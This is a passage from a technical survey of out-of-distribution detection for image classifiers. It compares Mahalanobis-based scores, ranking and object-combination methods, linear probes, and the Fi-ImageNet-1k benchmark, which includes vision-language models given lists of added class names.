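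4. Project a new image onto the axes of its predicted class, and calculate z = (q − m)ᵀ C⁻¹ (q − m), where q holds its 16 coordinates.
5. Put z and an existing score on a common scale, using correctly classified validation images, and subtract half of z from the existing score.

The axes must be the same for every image of a class. On ViT-B/16, two images of one class share only about five of their 32 active directions, so without fixed axes there would be no common coordinates in which to calculate a mean.

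An ablation then changed the directions and the covariance separately. Each row shows the near AUROC, in per cent, after adding a different version of z to Mahalanobis++.

| Directions | Covariance | ViT-B/16 | ResNet-50 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Mahalanobis++ alone) | – | 79.9 | 74.7 | 78.9 |
| 16 random | Each class's own | 79.6 | 74.5 | 78.5 |
| 16 most active | Shared by all classes | 80.6 | 74.8 | 80.4 |
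| 16 most active | None (plain distance) | 80.3 | 75.5 | 80.0 |
| 16 most active | Each class's own | 81.2 | 78.2 | 80.9 |
| All features | Each class's own, smoothed | 80.5 | 75.6 | 79.1 |

The full method added 1.4 points on the ViT, 2.0 on Swin-T and 3.5 on ResNet-50. Random directions gave no gain, even with each class's own covariance. On ResNet-50, nearly all of the 3.5-point gain required both the right directions and the class's own covariance.

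Having a small set of directions that suit each class seems to matter more than using a sparse autoencoder to find them. Shin and Kim also took each class's main directions of variation from principal component analysis, a standard method that needs no extra network. This did slightly better than the autoencoder on the ViT (81.6%) and Swin-T (81.4%), and worse on ResNet-50 (76.7%).

Combining two scores often helps regardless of which scores they are, so Shin and Kim checked whether adding z helps more than adding an established score. On ResNet-50, adding z raised the near AUROC by 4.8 points on average, compared with 1.9 for adding an established score. Adding z to pairs of established scores also improved all 714 combinations they tried.

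These results support the claim that near images deviate within the predicted class's directions, but the support for the claim about far images is weaker. On the two transformers, z alone reached an AUROC of about 89% on the iNaturalist plants but only 74% to 78% on Textures, whose images deviated little within those directions. Adding z to Mahalanobis++ on the ViT lowered the AUROC on far images from 93.3% to 92.3%.

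### Distances and rankings across the other classes

Instead of looking more closely at the predicted class, Kim and Yoon use an image's distances to all the class means, which vary more for familiar images than for novel ones. MahaVar adds this variance to Mahalanobis++:

S(x) = −min_c D_c + α Var_c(D_c)

where D_c is the squared distance to class c. Suppose that a familiar image has distances of 5, 25, 25 and 25, and a novel one has 5, 15, 15 and 15. Mahalanobis++ can't separate them, because the smallest distance is 5 for both. The variances are 75 and 18.75, so with α = 0.05 the scores become −1.25 and −4.06, and the familiar image correctly scores higher.

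The variance term raised the average AUROC of a ResNet-50, a Swin-B and a ViT-B from 85.6% to 86.9% on NINCO and from 71.5% to 73.0% on SSB-hard. Kim and Yoon chose α for each network using images from OpenImage-O, a far set, so they did not tune it to near classes. The variance alone is a poor score, with an average AUROC of 59.9% over the five test sets.

It also partly corrects the same fault that scaling the features does. It raised the average AUROC over the five sets by 6.5 points when added to the plain Mahalanobis score, but by only 0.9 points when added to Mahalanobis++.

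Kim and Yoon explain the pattern by neural collapse, the tendency of a well-trained classifier to pull each class's features towards their mean and to spread the class means evenly apart. They prove that familiar images then have a higher variance than a novel image if the novel image's features are nearly perpendicular to every class mean. With 1,000 classes, the cosine of the angle to each mean has to be below about 0.03, which means an angle of more than 88 degrees. A fur seal image whose features point towards the sea lion mean doesn't meet this condition, so the proof hardly applies to near classes.

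A second proof covers novel images at any distance but needs a stronger assumption, that the features of familiar images lie entirely in the space spanned by the class means. Kim and Yoon treat this as an idealisation, but they found that familiar images had, on average, a larger share of their features in that space than novel images did. This held in all 22 combinations of network and test set where the network had at least as many features as classes. ViT-B has only 768 features for 1,000 classes, so its class means can span the whole feature space. The variance term added 0.3 points on ViT-B, compared with 1.2 on each of the other two networks.

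The variance does not depend on which classes are close and which are distant. In *Mining the Shadows*, Denipitiyage, Menon and colleagues (2026) argue that the order in which a classifier ranks the other classes is also evidence of whether an image is novel. If a classifier labels an image as a dog but gives low scores to wolf and coyote, the image may not show a dog. In their mathematical model, a familiar image has traits specific to its class and traits shared with related classes, while a novel image has only a weaker form of the class-specific traits. They derive that a simple linear classifier will, on average, rank the remaining classes in the reverse order for novel images. It would rank golden retriever above goldfish for a familiar image of an Afghan hound, but below goldfish for a novel image mistaken for one.

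This assumption is least plausible for near classes. A new breed of dog has most of the traits that dogs share, so a classifier should rank golden retriever high for it as well. Denipitiyage and colleagues also point out that noise can hide the reversed order in an ordinary classifier.

They therefore strengthen the order by training a second network to copy the first one's class probabilities and ranking. The table gives the average FPR95 on near classes for ResNet-18 networks. The score is the gap between the largest logit and the average of the others. ImageNet-200 contains 200 of the ImageNet classes.

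| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 61.3% | 54.7% | 54.8% |
| Copying the probabilities | 31.3% | 54.5% | 54.2% |
| Copying the probabilities and the ranking | 30.1% | 53.1% | 51.6% |

The large improvement on CIFAR-10 comes almost entirely from copying the probabilities. The ranking contributes 1 to 3 points on each dataset. The score in the table depends only on the sizes of the logits, so swapping the logits for golden retriever and goldfish would not change it. The results show that this kind of training helps, but they don't test whether the order itself helps detect near images.

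### Combinations of objects

Dai and colleagues attribute missed near classes to simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to rely on the easiest cue in an image and neglect the rest. Their method, OCO, divides the image into several parts, classifies each one separately, and checks whether that combination of classes occurred in the training data. It then sorts images into three groups: those whose parts all receive the same class, those with a typical combination of classes, and those with an atypical one. Each group has its own score, based on how confidently the parts were classified.

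Of the images from 200 familiar ImageNet classes, 54.9% showed a typical combination, while 67.9% of the iNaturalist plant images showed an atypical one. The near images of SSB-hard had typical combinations more often than the plants did, so the method's main cue is weaker for the images that are hardest to detect. For example, a close-up of a fur seal on a rock has much the same combination as a close-up of a sea lion on a rock.

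Dai and colleagues motivate their method with a picture of a dog, which is a training class, next to a shark in the sea. The method lowers the classifier's confidence on this picture from 52.9% to 20.8%. Many SSB-hard images also contain a familiar object, so a method that rejects familiar objects in unusual surroundings could do well on SSB-hard without getting better at recognising new classes. Averaged over near and far sets, Dai and colleagues' method beat OODD, a recent competitor, by 2.1 points of AUROC on a ViT and 0.7 on DINOv2.

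### Novel classes that a linear rule can find

One direct way to test whether the features distinguish a new class from the familiar ones is to train a linear classifier on labelled examples of both. If it separates further images of the two groups, the features contain the difference. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) compared such classifiers with out-of-distribution scores fitted without any images of new classes.

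The clearest image result comes from a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the novel set. The linear rule had an AUROC of 95.3%, while the better of the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores had 63.5%. The gap to the best available score may be smaller, since MSP reaches 78.5% on the same datasets with a small network trained from scratch. Most of the study's other evidence comes from text, scanned documents, and measurements of how a network reacts when parts of it are switched off. There, the linear rule usually beat the best score by 2 to 10 points on near classes.

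A high result for the linear rule doesn't always mean that the features distinguish the classes. Balachandran also tested CIFAR-10 classifiers on STL-10, which shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10. The rule separated the two datasets almost perfectly, so it must have used something about the photographs other than their class. Lee and Kang found the same weakness in rules fitted to novel images. The comparison of CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 is fairer, because those two datasets are much more alike in style.

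The study began with a test that mistakenly used a training class, office memos, as a new class. One detector's AUROC on the memos was 32.6%, far below chance, because the data used to fit it included training examples of memos, so it scored memos as typical. When Balachandran removed the class and retrained the network, the AUROC rose to 91.1%.

A controlled version with CIFAR classes isolated the cause, which was including the "novel" class in the data used to fit the scores. With the network unchanged, the better of the two scores had an AUROC of 25% to 78% when the class was included and 81% to 100% when it was not. The linear rule separated the classes almost perfectly in both cases. A large gap between a linear rule and a score can therefore result from a faulty test as well as from a near class.

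Balachandran's warning rule flags a leak when the linear rule has an AUROC of at least 95% and the scores have AUROCs below 65%. On the CIFAR-100 classifier described above, it caught 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and raised one false alarm in 32 clean tests. An audit of 24 standard pairs of datasets found no leaks.

With an independent measure of nearness, Balachandran found almost no correlation (−0.035) between the gap and how near the new class is. Balachandran had first reported a correlation of −0.79, with the gap growing as the new class gets nearer, but retracted that claim because the original measure of nearness was itself a detection score.

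### How small a difference the Mahalanobis score can detect

Balachandran also proves a result that explains how a linear rule can succeed where the Mahalanobis score fails. Suppose familiar features follow a Gaussian and novel features follow the same Gaussian, shifted. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis score then depends on the size of the shift, measured in standard deviations, but not on its direction. The score has to weight all directions equally because it is fitted without examples of the novel class.

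The limit this sets can be calculated. With d features and a shift of δ standard deviations, the squared distance of familiar images averages d and has a variance of 2d. For novel images, the average is d + δ² and the variance is 2d + 4δ². With many features, both are close to normal distributions, so

AUROC ≈ Φ( δ² / √(4d + 4δ²) )

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. For the simulation by Ren and colleagues, with 1,024 features and a shift of 8, the formula gives 83.4%, close to the 83.1% they measured. A linear rule that knows the direction of the shift has an AUROC of Φ(δ/√2), however many features there are.

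The next table applies this to a network with 768 features. The third column is for the case where the whole shift lies within 16 directions and the score uses only those.

| Shift (standard deviations) | Mahalanobis, all 768 features | Mahalanobis, the right 16 directions | Known direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53% | 67% | 92% |
| 4 | 61% | 92% | 99.8% |
| 6 | 74% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 10 | 96% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

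A new class four standard deviations away can be separated almost perfectly if the direction of the shift is known, but the Mahalanobis score detects it only moderately better than guessing. Adding features on which the classes do not differ makes detection worse. Quadrupling the number of these features raises the shift needed for a given weak level of detection by about 40%.

The calculation also fits the ablation by Shin and Kim. Sixteen random directions out of 768 contain, on average, about 2% of the squared shift, which gives an AUROC of about 52% for a shift of four. By the same formula, 16 directions do as well as all 768 once they contain about 15% of the squared shift, and better if they contain more, so a small set can leave out most of the shift and still give a higher AUROC than the full set.

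Variation in feature length raises the limit further. With 768 features, the squared distance of familiar images varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 39. Making a familiar image's feature vector 10% longer raises its squared distance by at least 160 on average. A shift of six standard deviations adds only 36, so a length difference of this size would hide it.

Real features are not Gaussian, and novel classes differ from familiar ones in spread as well as position. The score is also the smallest of 1,000 distances, so a novel image has more chances to look familiar. The figures in the table therefore indicate how the limit behaves but don't predict results for a particular network.

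### Which explanations are compatible

Variable feature lengths, a poorly fitting shared covariance and hundreds of uninformative directions can all affect the same network, and each makes a small difference harder to detect with a distance. Mahalanobis++ deals with the lengths, and Shin and Kim's method and Kim and Yoon's method both improve on it. One uses deviations within a class and the other uses distances to the other classes, so combining them might help more than either does alone.

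Shin and Kim's explanation conflicts with that of Denipitiyage and colleagues for near classes. If near images activate the usual directions of the predicted class, they should also have many of the traits that this class shares with related classes, and the classifier's ranking of the other classes should look normal. If they lack the shared traits, the ranking should look wrong. The mathematical model by Denipitiyage and colleagues assumes that the shared traits are missing, which fits a far image mistaken for a dog better than an image of a new dog breed.

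When a score misses a new class, either the network's features do not distinguish that class from the training classes, or they do and the score does not reflect the difference. Li and colleagues demonstrated the first case with a network trained on only three classes, whose features for dogs and cats largely overlapped. The CIFAR-100 classifier that Balachandran tested is an example of the second. The same network can miss some new classes for the first reason and others for the second.

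Simplicity bias adds a third possibility, that the network detects the difference in some part of the image but loses it when it combines the parts into one feature vector. Fitting one linear rule to the final features and another to the parts would distinguish these possibilities. If the rule fitted to the final features could separate Galápagos fur seals from sea lions, the problem would be the score. If only the rule fitted to the parts could, the network would be losing the difference when it combines them. If neither could, that would suggest the network never learned the difference. The photographs of both animals would have to come from the same source, or the rules might learn to recognise the source instead.

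## Tests on the closest classes, checked image by image

A detector with a good average can still miss nearly every image of some new classes. NINCO has few enough classes to check each one separately. A newer test set, Fi-ImageNet-1k, consists of images that people once mistook for members of a training class.

### NINCO class by class

The best detector in the survey by Bitterwolf and colleagues, a pretrained ViT-B/16 with the Mahalanobis score, accepted 27.5% of the images in the average class. Few classes were close to that average. The detector accepted less than 10% of the images in 29 of the 64 classes and more than half in 17 others. Those 17 classes account for about 70% of the average.

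The table gives four of the hardest classes. The range covers all 11 scores on the same network.

| Novel class | Usually taken for | Accepted with Mahalanobis | Range over 11 scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat-faced spider | Barn spider | 91% | 88–100% |
| Donut | Bagel | 84% | 74–97% |
| Chicken quesadilla | Burrito | 73% | 73–99% |
| Spaghetti bolognese | Carbonara | 69% | 22–100% |

Most classes have about 100 images, so a rate of 84% could be off by about seven points either way.

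Bitterwolf and colleagues think people would also struggle with the cat-faced spider, and with the Galápagos fur seal, which the same detector nearly always accepted. They consider the three foods more obvious. Most people can tell a red meat sauce from a pale one, and a flat quesadilla from a rolled burrito. These are judgements about people, not measurements. People also know what a donut is, which helps them see that one isn't a bagel. The ViT may have had a similar advantage, because it was pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which has a "doughnut" class.

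No score did well on the spiders or the donuts. On the spaghetti, ReAct accepted only 22% of the photographs, while the nearest-neighbour score accepted all of them. The network's features therefore separated many plates of bolognese from carbonara, but most scores didn't use that difference.

Which classes are hard also depends on the network. With the Mahalanobis score, the ViT accepted 8% of the long-tailed silverfish images, while a pretrained ConvNeXt-B accepted 92%. For cupcakes, the ViT accepted more, 35% compared with 11% for the ConvNeXt-B. An engineer who expects a particular kind of novel object would learn more from the results for similar classes than from the average, and Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend publishing both.

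### New classes inside ImageNet's own validation set

Rozumnyi and colleagues presented Fi-ImageNet-1k in September 2026. It has 655 images from the ImageNet-1K validation set, covering 522 novel classes. Each image was labeled as one of the 1,000 training classes but belongs to none of them.

The candidates came from an earlier project, described in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), that relabelled all 50,000 validation images. Seven trained annotators worked through groups of related classes with suggestions from several models. They could also flag an image as "uncertain" or "no ImageNet-1k class" without naming what it showed. The researchers found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong and that 3.8% of the images showed no object from any training class.

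Rozumnyi and colleagues took the 2,597 flagged images and checked them in three stages:

1. Two annotators examined every image independently. They had a description written by the language model GPT-5.4, the results of a reverse image search, the original label, the training classes that an image-text model ranked closest, and a list of classes that people often confuse with the original one. Each annotator judged the image to be novel, familiar or ambiguous, and had to name the class of a novel image.
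2. If the two agreed, their verdict was final.
3. If they disagreed, a third annotator joined them. The image received a verdict only if all three agreed, and otherwise counted as ambiguous.

The annotators judged 655 images to be novel and 962 to contain a training-class object, and they left out the other 980 as ambiguous. In the second check, 197 of the 474 images that the earlier project had flagged as "no ImageNet-1k class" turned out to contain an object from a training class. Using those flags directly would have produced a test set about as contaminated as SSB-hard.

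Many of the novel images show something closely related to the original label, such as a tayra labelled "weasel", a black-footed cat labelled "lynx" or a concert tuba labelled "French horn". Others share little with the label except appearance, such as a cloudy sky labelled "wool". Animals make up 58% of the set.

Taking the novel images from the validation set also makes it much harder for a score to detect them by photographic style, which Yang and colleagues worried about with novel images from other sources. Both groups of images went through the same collection process, and people approved both as examples of training classes. Rozumnyi and colleagues note that some differences may remain. For example, people may mislabel images more often when the object is small or the view is unusual.

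### Results for eight classifiers

The familiar images in the test are the 48,365 validation images that are neither novel nor ambiguous. The table compares MSP with the best of 21 scores on each network.

| Network | FPR95, MSP | Lowest FPR95 | Score with the lowest FPR95 | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 85.8% | 80.2% | Relative Mahalanobis++ | 74.2% |
| SwinV2-B | 78.0% | 73.3% | NAC | 77.9% |
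| ConvNeXt-B | 78.0% | 69.2% | Relative Mahalanobis++ | 80.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 78.3% | 69.0% | Mahalanobis++ | 81.4% |
| DINOv2-g | 79.1% | 68.7% | ViM | 77.5% |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | 77.3% | 67.8% | Relative Mahalanobis++ | 83.1% |
| EVA02-L | 70.5% | 65.0% | Mahalanobis++ | 84.2% |
| DINOv3-7B | 80.2% | 64.4% | Relative Mahalanobis++ | 81.0% |

NAC, short for neuron activation coverage, measures whether the network's neurons are in states that were common on the training images.

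Even the best combination accepted 422 of the 655 novel images. Choosing the best score after seeing the results lowered FPR95 by an average of 8.7 points compared with MSP. Better scores help, but not nearly enough to make a usable detector.

Better networks also helped much less than on other tests. Going from ResNet-50 to EVA02-L lowered the best FPR95 by about a fifth here, but by more than two thirds on NINCO. Pretraining helped less too. Rozumnyi and colleagues extended the test to 30 classifiers, including seven pairs that differed in whether they had ImageNet-21K pretraining. Pretraining lowered the best FPR95 in all seven pairs, but by only 4.7 points on average. It lowered the FPR95 of Mahalanobis++ by 19 points in the ten designs that Müller and Hein tested on NINCO.

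Some scores have similar FPR95s but very different AUROCs. On EVA02-L, energy and relative Mahalanobis++ both accepted about two thirds of the novel images (FPR95s of 67.2% and 65.0%), but their AUROCs were 68.9% and 84.2%. From these figures, we estimate that a familiar image outranks one of the accepted novel images about 55% of the time with energy and about 77% with relative Mahalanobis++. Someone willing to reject more than 5% of familiar images would therefore gain much more with relative Mahalanobis++.

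### Difficulty and the margin of error

To compare test sets, Rozumnyi and colleagues kept the familiar images fixed and took the lowest FPR95 that any of the 21 scores reached on each set. This keeps a test set from looking hard just because one score works badly on it. The lowest FPR95, averaged over the eight networks, was 27.9% on NINCO, 36.6% on ImageNet-OOD, 49.0% on SSB-hard and 69.7% on Fi-ImageNet-1k. Fi-ImageNet-1k was the hardest of 15 test sets for every network. The next hardest was IN1k-OOD, a set of randomly chosen ImageNet-21K classes, at 55.6%.

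Fi-ImageNet-1k and IN1k-OOD are about equally hard for EVA02-L as measured by AUROC. But about a third of the IN1k-OOD images show an object from a training class, and EVA02-L did far better on both measures when tested on a sample without such images.

The small size of Fi-ImageNet-1k limits the precision of these results. If a detector's true acceptance rate is p, the standard error of the rate measured on n images is

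√( p(1 − p) / n )

For a rate of 65% measured on 655 images, the standard error is 1.9 points, which gives a 95% margin of about 3.7 points either way. Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested the effect of size by drawing 655 images at random from each of the other test sets 1,000 times. The average of the draws was always within 0.13 points of the result on the full set, so using a smaller test set makes the result less precise but does not make the test harder on average.

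A margin of this size is too small to explain the gap between Fi-ImageNet-1k and the other sets, but it matters for ranking detectors. The results for DINOv3-7B and EVA02-L differ by only four images. On every network, the two best scores are less than three points apart, so the test doesn't show which score is best for the closest classes.

NINCO's average is less precise than its 5,879 images suggest, because the images come from only 64 classes and results vary widely between classes. If we treat those classes as a random sample of possible novel classes, the ViT's 27.5% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. Fi-ImageNet-1k has fewer images, but they cover 522 classes.

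### Adding the names of other classes

Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested the eight image-text models they had used on ImageNet-O. These models compare an image with class names and need no training on ImageNet. With only the training-class names, the best of seven scores had an FPR95 between 71.8% and 87.0%, depending on the model. Two SigLIP models had the lowest FPR95, which was seven points higher than the best classifier's.

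The score for lists with added names is again K / (K + N), the share of an image's total similarity that falls on the training names. *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposed this score. Each training name adds exp(c / τ) to K, and each added name adds exp(c / τ) to N, where c is the cosine between the model's vectors for the image and the name, and τ is 0.01. Summing over the training names keeps the score high for a dog of a training breed even if the image matches two training breeds about equally well.

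One of the images in Fi-ImageNet-1k shows a Denison barb, a fish that ImageNet labelled "electric ray". Suppose its cosine is 0.28 with the closest training name and 0.25 with the closest added name, and that all other names are negligible. The score is then

1 / (1 + exp(−3)) = 0.95

and the detector accepts the fish. If someone adds "Denison barb" to the list and its cosine is 0.31, the score becomes

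1 / (1 + exp(−3) + exp(3)) = 0.05

The small τ makes this possible, since a difference of only 0.03 in cosine changes a term by a factor of 20.

Jiang and colleagues chose the 10,000 nouns and adjectives in WordNet least similar to the names of the training classes, so that a familiar image would rarely match one. The method worked well on the older ImageNet benchmark of mostly far images, with an FPR95 of 25.4%. But choosing the most distant words leaves out the names of classes similar to the training classes, which are needed for an image like the barb.

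Rozumnyi and colleagues instead asked GPT-5.4 for 20 easily confused categories for each training class, such as "Dutch shepherd" for "German shepherd", which produced about 19,600 names. They also tested EOE, an existing method that prompts a language model for 500 categories outside the whole set of training classes. The table gives FPR95 on Fi-ImageNet-1k for the weakest and strongest of the eight models, along with the average over all eight.

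| Names added to the training names | CLIP-B/16 | SigLIP2-g | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, best of seven scores | 87.0% | 71.8% | 77.8% |
| Distant words from WordNet | 80.2% | 68.9% | 74.6% |
| 500 categories from a language model (EOE) | 79.7% | 64.6% | 70.2% |
| 20 similar categories per class | 73.4% | 51.3% | 58.6% |
| Similar categories and distant words | 71.7% | 51.2% | 58.8% |
| True names of the 522 novel classes | 33.6% | 6.0% | 13.8% |

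On the similar categories, SigLIP2-g did 13 points better than the best classifier, even though it wasn't trained on ImageNet's labels. These figures are slightly optimistic because Rozumnyi and colleagues chose the EOE prompt and the number of WordNet words based on results on this test set.

The best list depends on what the novel images show. On the iNaturalist plants, the list of distant words gave an average FPR95 of 1.2%, and the list of similar categories gave 40.4%. On NINCO, the distant words were also better, at 44.9% against 50.4%. Using both lists together lowered the rate to 40.7%, which is still much worse than the best classifiers.

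Longer lists can also make detection worse. *NegRefine* (2025) notes that CLIP tends to match images more strongly to specific names than to general ones. If the list includes "oxeye daisy", for instance, a photograph of the training class "daisy" may match that name better than "daisy". Such matches lower the scores of familiar images, so the threshold has to fall to keep accepting 95% of them, and more novel images are accepted too. This may be why the similar categories stopped helping at 20 to 40 per class on Fi-ImageNet-1k. When Rozumnyi and colleagues used every name from ten runs of GPT-5.4, about 74 per class, the average FPR95 rose to 60.9%.

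Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-modal Proxy Evolving for OOD Detection with Vision-Language Models*, argue that any fixed list covers the possible new classes too thinly, so they change the list while the detector runs. On ImageNet-1K benchmarks, this reduced FPR95 by 46% compared with strong methods that use fixed lists. Their work predates Fi-ImageNet-1k, so it doesn't show whether the changing list would pick up names as specific as "Denison barb".

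### What the true names add

With the true names, SigLIP2-g accepted only about 39 of the 655 images. Only the list of names had changed, so, as on ImageNet-O, the features must already distinguish most of the novel images from the training classes. The detector had lacked the names of the alternatives, just as someone who had never heard of a tayra might call it a weasel despite seeing it clearly.

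This conclusion applies to image-text models. A test of names can't show whether the features of EVA02-L or DINOv3-7B contain the same differences, because these classifiers have no text to compare an image with.

The 6.0% is a rough limit on what better lists could achieve with this model and formula. A real detector couldn't use this list, because nobody would know the true names in advance. The list is also unrealistically short, with only the 522 names that belong to images in the test and no others that familiar images could match by accident. A list long enough to cover every possible novel class would include these names but also cause many more false matches, so its FPR95 would probably be well above 6%.

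### Selection by human error

Like ImageNet-O, Fi-ImageNet-1k contains only images that caused a mistake. People, rather than a ResNet-50, made the mistakes, so the selection doesn't target a particular network or score. But the best detector's 64.4% acceptance rate is for these mislabelled images, not for ordinary photographs of tayras or Denison barbs, which may be easier to recognise.

The selection can also make the test easier, because the annotators removed 980 ambiguous images, some of which may show novel classes that are even harder to identify. The annotators also saw GPT-5.4's description of each image before naming it. The same model wrote the lists of similar categories, so the lists may match the true names more often than they would if experts had named the images without its help. This could make the 51% result look better than it should.

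A more serious objection is that the training images were collected in much the same way as the validation set and probably contain similar mistakes. If some tayras in the training set are labelled "weasel", a classifier that accepts a tayra as a weasel is doing what it was trained to do. Volkov and colleagues relabelled only the validation set, so they can't say how common such cases are. But their corrected labels raised the measured accuracy of GPT-5.4 by 5.1 points and that of an EVA-02 classifier by only 0.05. We would expect this if classifiers trained on ImageNet had learned its labelling mistakes. That could also explain part of the advantage that image-text models have on this test once they have a good list of names.

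### Breeds and species

The annotators marked 358 of the 655 images as fine-grained, meaning that the object belongs to a class closely related to the original label, such as another breed, a species of the same genus or a nearly identical instrument. For some uses, calling a black-footed cat a lynx is harmless, and one could argue that a detector shouldn't have to reject the image.

The test is still hard without these images. With only the training names and a score equivalent to MSP, the eight image-text models accepted an average of 83.1% of the fine-grained images and 75.6% of the other 297. With EOE, the figures were 71.4% and 68.8%. Rozumnyi and colleagues report the two groups separately only for image-text models, so the gap may be larger for the classifiers.

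Some species may be impossible to identify from the picture alone. Volkov and colleagues describe a photograph that ImageNet labelled "Saharan horned viper" but that showed a sidewinder, an American snake that looks almost the same. The annotators confirmed this by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. Fi-ImageNet-1k doesn't include this image, because both snakes are training classes, but its annotators also used reverse image search. A score calculated from the pixels can't be expected to get an image right when the label depends on where the photograph came from.

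The low error with the true names suggests that such images are rare in Fi-ImageNet-1k, since SigLIP2-g rejected 94% of the set without any information about where the photographs came from. However, the models learned from captioned web pictures, and ImageNet's photographs also came from the web, so their training data may include some of these photographs with the correct names.
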